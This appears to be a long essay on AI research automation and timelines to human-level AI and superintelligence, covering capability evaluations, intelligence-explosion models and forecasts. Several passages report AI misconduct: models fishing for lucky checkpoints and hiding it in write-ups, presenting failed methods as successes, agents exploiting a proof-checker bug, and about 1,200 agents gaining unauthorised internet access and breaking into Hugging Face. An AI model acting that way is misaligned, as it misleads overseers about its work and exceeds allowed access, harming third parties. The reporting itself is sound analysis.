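$$M = \frac{\text{expert's chip time}}{\text{model's chip time}}$$

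Claude Opus 5.5 did best, with an *M* of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it needed less than half the experts' chip time. It cost $282 per attempt, compared with $9,123 for an expert. GPT-4's *M* was 0.03. Since December 2025, the best models' *M* has doubled every three months, compared with every 14 months before that.

The models' final results improved more slowly. Performance, measured by how far a solution had advanced beyond a weak starting point when time ran out, doubled about every 14.6 months over the whole period, with no clear acceleration. So models have recently improved more in how quickly they reach a good result than in how good their best result is.

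Most research also lacks TasteVal's quick and reliable scores. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, Claude Opus 5.0's *M* fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance, and the comparison is unfair to the model because the experts could see their scores. Still, the result suggests that some of the models' apparent taste is skill at using a score that someone else has provided.

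### Inventing a method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a harder test, in which Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of chip time, without internet access, to develop a new technique for the later stages of training. Epoch AI judged the results against Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. SDPO comes from a recent paper that neither model had seen.

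Neither GPT-5.6 Sol's method nor Fable 5's came close to matching SDPO's gain. GPT-5.6 Sol's method, which seems to be copied from older ones, achieved 35% of that gain on a generous assessment, and 15% after adjusting for how much it slowed training. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

Opus 5.5 is a newer model than these two, but the main reason it could beat experts on TasteVal while they failed here is probably that TasteVal didn't require invention. Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI classify 540 of the models' final solutions by originality, and it found no component that was new to the literature. The experts didn't invent anything either. Of their solutions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined known components and 8% changed a component. A model can do very well on such tasks by searching quickly through known techniques and keeping what raises the score. This approach may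 even hinder invention, since the first version of a new method often does worse than a well-tuned old one.

The human standards also differ. On TasteVal, a model competes with the best of a few experts, who have 40 hours of chip time. Epoch AI's standard is SDPO, a published success, and other teams presumably spent just as much effort on ideas that failed. A human team with 3,000 hours of chip time would probably not often invent something as good. Epoch AI's result shows that these models couldn't match a successful research project, but they might still match a typical one.

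Lack of ideas wasn't the only problem. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, which came out while Epoch AI was finishing the study, had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, but neither managed to reproduce the full method. Astra rebuilt part of it and got the highest score of any model, but still scored below the original. Fable 5.1 tried SDPO and gave up after several bad results.

Models also handle random variation badly. Two identical training runs give slightly different scores, so a researcher who repeats a run often enough will eventually get a good score by luck. Both models that Epoch AI originally tested knowingly exploited this. Fable 5 described its repeated runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" and barely mentioned them in its write-up, while Sol didn't mention its repeated runs at all. On TasteVal, the strongest experts began by measuring how much identical runs varied,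 and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether a result was due to luck. TasteVal's hidden test data limit how much a model can gain from luck, but a researcher working on an open question has to guard against it herself.

### Choosing what to work on

TasteVal gives models the research problem, whereas leading scientists also have to choose one. The ability to choose well is much harder to measure. In a test by Anthropic called TASTE, models read 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and pick the better one in each. Fable 5 agreed with the experts' choice 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and an estimated 77% for human researchers. But the experts hardly agreed with each other at all until they had discussed their ratings and Anthropic had removed the ones they felt unsure about, so the test covers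 only the clearer cases.

*IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave six models research literature up to 2025. To avoid relying on experts' opinions, it compared over 90,000 of the models' proposals with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The models matched human researchers on broad directions but were far behind on concrete approaches. With this method, however, even a brilliant proposal scores badly if nobody happened to pursue it.

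In political science, models have a different weakness. Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models design better studies than those a leading political scientist has published, but mostly fail to pick better questions. Models do better with smaller decisions. *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack* describes an Anthropic test based on real research sessions, in which judges preferred Claude Opus 4.7's choice of next step to the researcher's own half the time, and Claude Mythos's 60% of the time.

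Weakness at choosing research questions may not matter much for automating AI research, because people can provide the questions. For example, continual learning is on nearly every list of missing abilities, so people already know it is worth studying. Weakness at choosing a concrete approach is a bigger obstacle, because people have known about catastrophic forgetting since 1989 and still disagree about how to solve it.

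### Limits on computing power

AI systems doing research would have to share a limited number of chips with their experiments. A company might have a million copies of an excellent AI researcher and still be able to run only a few large experiments a month. The speed of research could then increase far less than the number of researchers.

This objection is strong against a sudden explosion of progress but weaker against the hand-off argument, which requires AI only to keep up with the researchers it replaces. With the same chips and equally good research taste, AI would run experiments just as useful as theirs and probably lose less time between them.

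AI might also learn to do more with the same chips. One way is to think longer before using them. Jaffe and Sherburn made Claude Opus 5.0 keep reasoning between and during experiments, which seemed to cut the chip time it needed by a factor of 1.38, though total cost rose 53%. The confidence interval for that factor, 0.86 to 2.18, includes 1, which would mean no benefit. Another way is to predict an experiment's result and skip the experiment if the result seems obvious. When models predicted the scores of 1,173 past experiments, the best models' errors were about halfway between the error from guessing the same score as last time and the smallest error that random variation allows.

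Eli Lifland of AI Futures adds that companies with plenty of AI labour could shift to research that needs less computing power. According to Lorica, METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress at Anthropic from accelerating further over the next year. This is some reason to think a shortage of computing power won't prevent that acceleration, although most of the supporting evidence is secret.

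### Results that are hard to check

Epoch AI's two models made failed methods look like successes, and Owen and Bye conclude that a person would have to carefully check all the research done by an AI that does this. The checking could take up most of the time the AI saves. If one reported discovery in 20 is real, and an expert needs two days to check each report, finding each real discovery takes 40 days of expert work on average.

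Automatic checks can help, because a lot of AI research has measurable goals. A company can test a new training method by using it to train a model and scoring that model on problems the AI researcher has never seen. But a method that works on a small model may fail on a large one, and large tests are expensive. Some of the most important missing abilities are also slow to check, such as a model's ability to update its own weights and still be reliable after six months in an office.

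Checking the AI's work is therefore a more serious problem for the hand-off than computing power. Human researchers also make mistakes and exaggerate, but they have reputations to protect, and their colleagues usually know whom to trust. An AI that hides its failures could be worse than no AI, since it could mislead a whole company. To take over research, AI needs to report its results honestly as well as get good ones.

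### Research that needs the missing abilities

The hand-off argument is circular if AI research requires the same abilities that AI is supposed to develop. A good researcher learns from months of failed experiments and keeps a project on course for a year. If this requires humanlike learning, people will have to invent it before AI can take over the research.

Current systems still fall short at ordinary research work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that lead its general index of AI capability. The cause may be poor judgement, missing context or weak long-term learning, and better training could fix some of these without any new method.

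The usual reply is that AI can help researchers make the missing advance without replacing them completely. METR made this point in May, objecting that Anthropic's argument overlooked the chance of substantial acceleration before full automation. Its November findings suggest that AI was speeding up research a great deal by then, despite the weaknesses these tests had found. METR also judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models of mid-July had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

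The reply avoids circularity by weakening the conclusion. If people still provide the key ideas or have to check everything, AI speeds up the remaining advances, but people are still needed to make them. The size of the speedup depends on which part of the work is hardest. AI that is excellent at running experiments would help a lot if continual learning needs a long search through variations of known methods, as Amodei's optimism implies. It would help much less if the problem needs a new idea like the transformer, since models haven't yet shown that they can invent methods as good as even SDPO.

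Research also can't supply everything that human-level AI needs. An automated laboratory could design a robot hand and a better way to train the robot, but somebody would have to build the hand, and the training might need recordings of real work that take months to collect. Employers and patients could refuse to share the private data from which an AI would learn their needs. Better algorithms would reduce the data required, perhaps greatly, but not to zero. The hand-off argument is therefore stronger for the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel's definition of AGI, which covers mainly non-physical work, than for HLMI or FAOL.

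## Advances needed only beyond human level

AI that took over AI research could keep improving after it reached human level. In June 2026, Genewein and colleagues described four ways it might then reach superintelligence: more scale, new paradigms, large collectives of AI systems, and recursive improvement, in which AI improves AI. All four could happen at once, but only scale has a past trend to extrapolate.

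### More scale and new paradigms

Scaling requires more computing power, more data and larger models. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that effective compute grows tenfold a year. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion, so for every copy of a model that runs today, developers could run more copies than there are people.

Developers could instead use the extra compute to build a more capable model, but the return on that is uncertain. One argument for scale is that intelligence is a kind of search through possible ideas and plans, so more computing power should find better ones. But the gain also depends on the search method. Chess, for example, has far too many possible games to search, and the best programs win by concentrating on the few moves that deserve attention. If a model searches badly, extra computing power soon achieves little until someone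 improves the method. Scaling could also stall for lack of data, money or chips, or because chips spend too much time waiting for data from one another.

Genewein and colleagues divide new methods into evolutions of the current paradigm and paradigm shifts. The evolutions include continual learning, much longer memory and more reliable decision-making. Many researchers already work on these, and human-level AI will need some of them. A paradigm shift would be a more drastic change, such as a new architecture, chips that imitate neurons, or reinforcement learning in place of pretraining on text. It might greatly reduce the data or energy that AI needs, but nobody can say when one will come. A new design may also show its advantages only at large scale, and reaching that scale is expensive because existing chips and software suit the transformer.

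A paradigm shift might be unavoidable if current models face an "abstraction barrier", meaning that they cannot form new concepts from raw observations. They may face one because they learn mostly from text in which people have already described the world using concepts such as force and cause. Genewein and colleagues think it highly improbable that a modern model would arrive at general relativity if it were trained on as much text as today's models but with only the science known before Newton.

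This thought experiment is a harsh test of the model, because physicists took more than two centuries to get from Newton to Einstein and made many new measurements along the way. A model that failed might only have lacked those measurements. If the barrier to inventing concepts is real, it would matter much more for going beyond human knowledge than for matching ordinary workers, who rarely need to invent one.

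### Collectives and recursive improvement

A group of AI systems might be superintelligent even if each member were only as capable as a person. It would need a lot of computing power and a good way to divide the work. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how many AI researchers one company could run. OpenAI can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and models used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks lasting up to eight hours:

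$$\frac{10^{13}\ \text{tokens a day}}{5\times10^{5}\ \text{tokens per researcher-day}} = 2\times10^{7}\ \text{researchers}$$

The true figure could be ten times higher or lower than 20 million. The estimate also assumes that an expert-level AI would cost no more to run than today's models.

A group of AIs would have advantages over a human organisation. A developer can copy an AI along with everything it has learned, and identical copies can directly share what they learn. An AI chief executive could talk to every employee instead of relying on layers of managers as a human one does.

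However, larger groups take more effort to coordinate, and some problems can't be split up. It is also unclear how much copies of one model add to each other's thinking. Today's groups benefit mostly from working in parallel and little from real specialisation. Bad ideas can also spread as quickly as good ones. Genewein and colleagues describe an experiment in which agents at a simulated conference had to prove mathematical conjectures. One agent found a bug in the proof checker that let it replace a hard problem with a trivial one, and others soon copied the trick. Some agents protested and organised a boycott, but they had no power to punish those that cheated.

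AI can drive recursive improvement by writing better code for its successors, designing better chips, or producing proofs, programs and training data that later systems reuse. Groups of AI systems can also specialise, which frees computing power for still larger groups.

The main attraction of using AI systems as researchers is that their number can be increased quickly. Maintaining the historical pace of chip improvement now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. Training that many people takes years, but a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers within hours by reassigning chips from other work, or within weeks by installing new chips.

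Those researchers would still have to wait for experiments to finish, and their improvements might get smaller with each round. They would also need a reliable way to tell whether a new system was better. Once AI surpasses every expert, developers can no longer check its answers against an expert's, and a system trained to raise its score may learn to exploit flaws in the test. Genewein and colleagues consider this unsolved problem a serious threat to further progress.

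### Universal AI

There is a theoretical upper limit to intelligence, which Genewein and colleagues call Universal AI. Its mathematical form is an imaginary agent named AIXI, which considers every computer program that could be producing what it observes. AIXI gives shorter programs more weight, drops those that its observations contradict, and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward across the rest.

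For example, after the numbers 2, 4 and 8, a program that keeps doubling predicts 16. A program that lists 2, 4, 8 and 15 also fits so far, but it is likely to be longer as the list grows. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so a program ten bits longer has 1/1,024 of the weight.

The same weighting gives a measure of intelligence, the Legg-Hutter score:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

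Here π is the agent, μ is a task and its surroundings, *K* is the length of the shortest program that describes them, and *V* is the total reward the agent can expect. AIXI has the highest possible score by definition, although a specialised program could beat it at a particular task.

AIXI considers infinitely many programs, so no computer could run it. Researchers have designed runnable approximations that improve with more computing power, but for the simplest ones to improve steadily, computing power would have to grow impossibly fast. The theory therefore doesn't show how to build superintelligence or when it will arrive. It does suggest that intelligence is a continuous scale, with nothing special about the human level.

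### When improvement sustains itself

As AI gets better at research, progress speeds up, but the remaining ideas also get harder to find. For progress to keep accelerating without more chips or people, each doubling of research speed must take less time than the last. If *b* is the ratio between one doubling time and the one before it, and the first doubling takes *T*₁, then *n* doublings take

$$T_n = T_1\,\frac{1-b^{\,n}}{1-b}$$

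The table assumes that the first doubling takes 12 months.

| Doubling | Research speed reached | Months needed if *b* = 0.7 | Total months | Months needed if *b* = 1.2 | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 2× | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2nd | 4× | 8.4 | 20.4 | 14.4 | 26.4 |
| 3rd | 8× | 5.9 | 26.3 | 17.3 | 43.7 |
| 4th | 16× | 4.1 | 30.4 | 20.7 | 64.4 |
| 5th | 32× | 2.9 | 33.3 | 24.9 | 89.3 |
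| 10th | 1,024× | 0.5 | 38.9 | 61.9 | 311.5 |

With a ratio of 0.7, the total stays below 40 months no matter how many doublings there are. That would make research infinitely fast in finite time, which is impossible, so the ratio must eventually rise as AI approaches physical limits. With a ratio of 1.2, research still gets faster, but the first ten doublings take 26 years.

In December 2025, AI Futures estimated this ratio for when AI has fully automated AI research, holding coding ability and computing power fixed to isolate the effect of research taste. The median ratio was 1.2. Doublings got faster in 38% of simulations, including 17% in which the ratio was below 0.7. In the other 62%, better taste alone didn't produce a lasting acceleration. Progress would be faster than these ratios imply if computing power kept growing.

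The AI Futures Project changed its model in 2026 to include the training needed to turn a software improvement into a better AI, which made very fast progress less likely in its forecasts. Chan and colleagues note that the largest training runs can take three months or more, while the sixth doubling in the 0.7 series takes only two months. Developers might avoid some of this delay by improving an existing model instead of training a new one. One of the project's forecasters also added a 25% chance of unknown delays that would keep AI from going from an Automated Coder to matching top experts in under six months. Another forecaster slightly raised an earlier estimate of how quickly research taste improves, which makes fast progress more likely.

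Other researchers start from past gains in efficiency instead of research taste. They estimate *r*, the number of times software doubles in quality when the total research effort behind it doubles. Progress accelerates if *r* is above 1. AI Futures converts it to the ratio between doubling times as follows:

$$b = 2^{\,1/r-1}$$

*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, from the research organisation Forethought, gives *r* a median of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6, with about a 60% chance that progress accelerates at first. If *r* is 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the one before. If the first doubling took a year, ten doublings would take a little over six years, compared with ten years at a constant pace. So progress can accelerate by itself without dramatic changes in the first few months.

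Chan and colleagues project faster progress by averaging estimates from three areas of AI research. In their projection, the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months and each later doubling takes 76% as long as the one before, so progress becomes ten times as fast after about 17 months. But the estimates come from a period when computing power was also growing rapidly. If some of the gains credited to software depended on that growth, *r* would be lower with a fixed supply of chips.

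A single number may also hide which part of the process limits progress. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) separates the share of research tasks that AI can do from the amount of work it does per unit of computing power. If AI learns new tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips have to cover more tasks, and if it only becomes more efficient, the tasks that still need people limit progress. Lasting acceleration therefore requires two ratios like *r* to exceed 1. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency. When the inputs vary across their plausible ranges, both ratios exceed 1 in 49% of simulations, and the efficiency ratio is the lower of the two in 80%.

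Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not a probability, and the model leaves out the chips needed for experiments. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that if extra thinking is a poor enough substitute for computing power, a fixed supply of chips caps effective research effort, however many AI researchers there are. In that case, software alone could produce an explosion only under conditions in which a constant number of human researchers could also have produced one.

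### Which advances can wait

An advance is not needed to reach human-level AI if a system could meet the chosen definition without it. The table applies this test to five candidate advances, and its entries are judgements. In the table, "a cost limit" means a definition that caps the system's cost relative to human labour.

| Advance | Needed for human level if cost doesn't matter? | Needed with a cost limit? | Use beyond human level |
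|---|---|---|---|
| Learning more efficiently than people | No | Probably not | Mastering fields with very little data |
| New architectures | Only if current ones can't supply a missing ability | Also if current ones stay too expensive | Possibly large gains in ability and efficiency |
| Cheaper hardware | No | Possibly | Running more and larger systems |
| Faster physical experiments | No | No | Speeding up science that depends on real-world tests |
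| Coordination among millions of copies | No | No | Outperforming whole research fields |

Learning more efficiently than people is the clearest example of an advance needed only beyond human level. Even ARC Prize's definition, which is strict about learning, requires AI only to match human efficiency. Reaching that level may itself be far off. Forethought estimates that if the first AI to automate AI research takes 10²⁸ operations to train, training efficiency could still improve about 10,000-fold before it matched human learning. Further gains would be possible after that.

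Cost is the main reason an advance moves onto the list of those needed for human-level AI. HLMI and FAOL require machines to be cheaper than human workers, and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel allows up to five times the cost of human labour. A system that did every office job well but cost 50 times as much as the people it would replace could meet the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues, which has no cost limit, but not the panel's. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, the system would come within the panel's limit after about 20 months and match the cost of human workers in under three years.

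Most of that fall comes from better software. Hardware improves only about 1.5-fold a year, so hardware alone would take nearly six years to cut the cost tenfold. These definitions may therefore require AI to be cheaper to run without requiring a breakthrough in chips. Costs would fall less if more capable systems also needed much more computation for each task.

No definition of human-level AI requires faster physical experiments, since human scientists have to wait for the same results. But superintelligence, as Genewein and colleagues describe it, should do ten years of a research field's work in perhaps one. A medical trial that follows patients for five years can't be finished in one, so a superintelligence would have to find a faster test or a good enough simulation. Some biological systems may be too complex to simulate accurately.

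Whether superintelligence requires coordination among millions of copies depends on whether it has to outperform an individual or an organisation. AI Futures compares it with the best individual, so one very capable system might be enough. Genewein and colleagues compare it with a large organisation, which would probably be harder for a single system to match than for a well-organised group of systems. Human-level AI needs ordinary teamwork at most, such as working with colleagues or managing a department.

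### Why the two lists overlap

AI abilities are uneven, so AI doesn't surpass people at everything at once. It can already prove theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for generations, yet the best models failed to meet Epoch AI's standard for an employee. Chan and colleagues expect that AI could be superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics and cybersecurity long before it is superhuman in general. Some effects of superintelligence could therefore appear before AI reaches human level under most definitions.

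Advances from the long-run list can also arrive early. Chan and colleagues describe an incident in 2026 in which OpenAI gave about 1,200 agents cybersecurity tests to complete separately. The agents set up a makeshift message board, coordinated their work, gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. There were far fewer agents than the millions in the table, but the incident shows that agents can coordinate on a large scale before each one has every human ability. The lists are based on which advances a definition requires, and those advances may arrive in a quite different order.

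One discovery may also count towards both goals. Suppose researchers find a way for an AI to learn a new job from experience as quickly as a person does. Continual learning of this kind might be the last advance needed for human level. It might also take AI past people at learning almost immediately, because copies can pool their experience and so learn much faster as a group than any person. Making AI cheaper to run could also serve both goals, by bringing a system under a cost limit for human level and by allowing many more AI systems to do research on the next one.

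Whether some abilities are needed for human-level AI or only beyond it depends on which people AI is compared with. Genewein and colleagues use the philosopher Margaret Boden's distinction between combining familiar ideas, exploring an existing field, and creating a new way of thinking. They place AI's achievements so far mostly in the first two groups and suggest that the third, which includes inventing relativity, may be the hallmark of superintelligence. Hassabis's stricter definition of AGI already requires this third kind of ability.

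## Forecasting by extrapolating trends and modelling inputs

Most forecasting models extrapolate something that has grown fairly steadily, such as computing power or the speed of programmers who use AI. The forecaster guesses how much of it human-level AI would take and works out when the trend will reach that level. These models don't list the abilities that AI lacks, so they can account for a missing ability only by raising the requirement or slowing the trend. If the ability depends on an idea that nobody has had yet, the model may give a date that is too early.

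### Computing power measured against the brain

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimated how much computation it would take to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with at least as large an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution. Cotra averaged several guesses based on biology. Some started from the computing power of a human brain and allowed for planning ranges from seconds to years. Another was the total computation done by every nervous system since animals evolved.

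In Cotra's method, no particular ability is necessary. Long-range planning only increases the computation needed for training, and all other abilities are assumed to emerge with enough of it. To allow for this being wrong, Cotra gave 10% weight to the possibility that all of her anchors were far too low, according to Epoch AI. *Biological Anchors*, on Astral Codex Ten, reports that she put the chance of transformative AI by 2031 at 10%, with a median of about 2050.

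The date depends on how fast effective compute grows. If AI needs *F* times as much as today and the supply multiplies by *g* each year, the wait is

$$t = \frac{\log F}{\log g}$$

If human-level AI needs a trillion times the effective compute of GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, then 3.6-fold growth a year would get there in nearly 22 years, around 2042. At 10.7-fold growth a year, it would take less than 12 years, until about 2032.

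Those are the expected and actual growth rates, which Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* takes from a 2025 review by John Crox. The post attributes most of the error to algorithms. Cotra expected algorithmic efficiency to rise by about 30% a year, but it roughly tripled each year. She had relied mainly on a study of image recognition, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 network halved every 16 months, and then assumed slower progress for transformative AI. Researchers had probably already found the easy improvements in image recognition, while language models still had plenty left. Cotra had warned that algorithmic progress was the part of the model she had spent the least time on.

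Eliezer Yudkowsky, a critic of the report, expected a new paradigm that a measure like effective compute couldn't represent. According to Astral Codex Ten, nothing since 2020 has been big enough to count as one, including reasoning models. That seems right on Khoja and Hiscott's scale, which classes reasoning models as a standard breakthrough rather than a paradigm shift. But six years without needing a paradigm shift is only moderate evidence that the missing abilities won't need one, since existing methods haven't supplied them.

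### Davidson's gap between 20% and 100% of tasks

In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) kept Cotra's estimates of the total requirement and asked how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. "Readily" means that businesses could profitably automate the tasks within a year if they made it a priority.

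His best guess was that the second kind of AI needs 10,000 times as much effective compute to train as the first, though he found anything from ten times to 100 million times plausible. He then estimated how long it would take to cross that gap, adding more detail each time:

| What the calculation includes | Years from 20% to 100% |
|---|---|
| The gap divided by average growth in effective compute | 8 |
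| A fuller account of investment and its bottlenecks | 12 |
| AI also speeding up research and the economy | 5 |
| A range of values for every assumption (median) | 3 |

The last figure is lower partly because a very large gap doesn't fit with human-level AI being easy to train, and partly because AI research may be easier to automate than other work. The middle 80% of simulations ranged from 0.8 to 12.5 years.

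Davidson's target is AI that can do nearly every cognitive task at the level of a human professional, which requires learning and judgement that current systems lack. Yet the model explicitly excludes new paradigms. It assumes that enough computing power would have produced human-level AI with the methods of 2020, and that better algorithms only reduce the amount needed. It also leaves out training data and environments. The model therefore treats a task such as learning one employer's taste from a few corrections as achievable with enough computation, even if in practice no amount would be enough without a better way to learn.

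Davidson's median date for human-level AI was 2043, ten years earlier than the one he got from Cotra's model, because he allowed for AI speeding up research and for higher spending. When Crox put in newer growth figures, the date moved to 2030. AI Futures reports updated medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s. At 10.7-fold annual growth, even the simple division in the first row of the table gives less than four years instead of eight. These corrections show that AI developers are closing the gap faster than expected, but none of them tested whether the 10,000-fold gap or the total requirement was estimated correctly.

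### Time horizon as a measure of coding ability

AI Futures argued in December 2025 that benchmark performance had become a better guide than comparisons with the brain to how much effective compute AI needs. Its AI Futures Model forecasts an Automated Coder first and then research taste, and only roughly translates these into broader abilities. So the model doesn't include physical skill, or even lasting learning, as a requirement for the Automated Coder.

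The model originally relied on METR's time horizons. Eli Lifland of AI Futures told AXRP, in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, that this method's two biggest weaknesses are having to decide which horizon would be long enough to replace a coding staff and whether each doubling takes as long as the last.

Lifland expects doublings to get faster because an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon, which a steady exponential never reaches. He also thinks that going from 100-year tasks to 500-year tasks takes fewer new skills than going from one minute to five, because by then an AI would already be good at planning and correcting its mistakes. This reasoning makes sense as a description of the end point, but it doesn't establish when doublings will speed up. Lifland set the curve mostly by intuition, with some weight on fitting past data.

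Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, had an 80% horizon of about three hours. Kokotajlo's requirement for an Automated Coder was an 80% horizon of one year, down from three. Counting a year as 2,000 working hours, and starting with a doubling time of four months, gives these waits:

| Required 80% horizon | Every doubling takes 4 months | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last |
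|---|---|---|
| 1 working year | 37 months | 25 months |
| 3 working years | 44 months | 27 months |

With faster and faster doublings, the horizon becomes infinite after 40 months, so even an enormous requirement doesn't delay the date much.

### Coding uplift and revenue

In August 2026 Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways of estimating when an Automated Coder will arrive. They give most weight to coding uplift. An uplift of 1 means AI makes no difference, so they assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. If the current uplift is *u*₀, the uplift of an Automated Coder is *u*ᴀᴄ and the doubling time is *d*, the wait is

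$$t = d\,\log_2\!\left(\frac{u_{AC}-1}{u_0-1}\right)$$

Kokotajlo's median estimates were a current uplift of 2, a required uplift of 20 and a doubling time of five months. Uplift minus one has to rise from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, so the resulting date is May 2028.

The current uplift and the doubling time are both uncertain. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound for the uplift, because a METR study found 1.04 to 1.2 and METR thought the people who took part made its results too low. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4. The table shows the wait in months for different combinations, with the requirement fixed at 20:

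| Current uplift | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | 31 | 44 | 71 |
| 1.2 | 23 | 33 | 53 |
| 2 | 15 | 21 | 34 |
| 4 | 9 | 13 | 21 |

Counting from August 2026, the dates range from May 2027 to July 2032. Raising the requirement from 20 to 32, the median in the full model, adds less than four months to Kokotajlo's estimate. So you need to know how much AI helps programmers now, which is still disputed, but you don't need to know exactly what an Automated Coder requires, as you do with time horizons.

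The doubling time rests on weak evidence too. Uplift in Anthropic's staff surveys went from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Uplift minus one therefore rose from 0.25 to 3, which is 3.6 doublings, or one every two months. AI Futures Project lengthened the doubling time to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was above the usual trend, and Kokotajlo lengthened it again out of respect for colleagues who thought growth was slower. Exaggeration by the staff wouldn't affect the doubling time if it inflated uplift minus one by the same factor in both surveys. But the first figure is a median for 30 heavy users of Claude Code and the second is a geometric mean, so some of the growth may come from comparing different groups and different averages.

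Brendan Halstead, another of the forecasters, recognises that a missing ability could slow the uplift trend. He suspects that weaknesses in AI's honesty and its judgement about what is true might hold back coding once its technical skill is high enough. These weaknesses have presumably limited uplift already, so the trend partly reflects them. But if honesty and judgement improve more slowly than technical skill, they will limit uplift more and more.

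The third method uses revenue. So far, the leading AI company's annual revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on Epoch AI's capability index. The forecasters extend that relationship and guess how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. They expect revenue to grow five- to sevenfold a year, so if their guess were ten times too low, the forecast date would be 14 to 17 months too early. This method doesn't identify which abilities are needed, and revenue can rise for reasons unrelated to coding, such as a company using more of its chips to serve customers.

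All three methods gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the same few people chose the numbers for each method, and they acknowledge they may have unconsciously leaned towards their existing views. The methods also share a model of how fast effective compute will grow.

### METR's simpler model

The AI Futures Model has 33 parameters. In February 2026, Thomas Kwa built a model with eight, described in METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*. Kwa argued that the larger model was far too sensitive to time horizon. Changing one parameter, which sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the time horizon gets, could move its forecast for the Automated Coder from 2028 to 2049. AI Futures had found a smaller effect in December 2025, when replacing the model's accelerating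 curve with a steady exponential moved Kokotajlo's date five years later, to 2034.

Kwa leaves out time horizon and research taste. In this model, the share of AI research tasks that AI can do depends directly on effective compute *E*:

$$f = \frac{1}{1+(E_{50}/E)^{v}}$$

*E*₅₀ is the level at which AI can do half of the tasks, and *v* determines how quickly more effective compute leads to more automation. The share approaches 100% but never gets there. People do whatever AI can't, so if AI does half the tasks, they have twice as much time for the rest. Research output is then

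$$R = \left(\frac{L}{1-f}\right)^{\alpha} C^{\zeta}$$

where *L* is human labour, *C* is computing power, and α and ζ set how much each contributes. Research improves the efficiency of software, which raises *E* and automates more tasks, although each improvement is harder to find than the last.

The median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032. Kwa thought AI could do between a quarter and a half of the tasks in January 2026. Going from half to 99% would take about 1,000 times more effective compute at the fast end of the plausible range for *v*, and about 240 million times more at the slow end. If effective compute keeps growing 13-fold a year, roughly the initial pace in the model, those increases would take 2.7 and 7.5 years. The full model also includes slower growth in computing power after 2029 and faster research as automation spreads, which partly offset each other.

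METR concludes that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress is deliberately slowed or "hits a wall". Hitting a wall would mean that growth in computing power and staff slows around 2030, nobody finds a better architecture, and companies run out of new things worth spending money on. In Kwa's simulations, superhuman AI researchers arrived after 2036 only when automation was slow and returns diminished steeply.

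However, the smooth curve assumes that AI can acquire every ability from more effective compute. If 5% of research tasks required learning from months of experience, and AI couldn't do that, automation would stop at 95%. People could then never work more than 20 times as fast, whereas at 99% they would work 100 times as fast. Kwa's model is a useful check on the larger model because it gets a fairly early date without assuming that time horizons grow faster and faster. It is much less useful for judging whether AI still needs a breakthrough, since both models assume that automation keeps rising with effective compute.

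### Why the forecasts keep moving

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and others published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI goes from automating coding to superintelligence during 2027. Even then, the scenario was faster than they expected. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that Kokotajlo's median for the intelligence explosion had moved from 2027 to 2028 while they were writing, and that other members of the team had later dates. The table lists Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians since then. The milestones aren't identical, so small differences between the first two rows mean little.

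| Forecast | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 (intelligence explosion) | 2030 (superhuman coder) | – |
| December 2025 | Late 2029 (Automated Coder) | Early 2032 (Automated Coder) | Modelling |
| April 2026 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Evidence |
| August 2026 | November 2027 | January 2030 | New methods and new evidence |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 | Superhuman AI Researcher likely in 2027 | Evidence |

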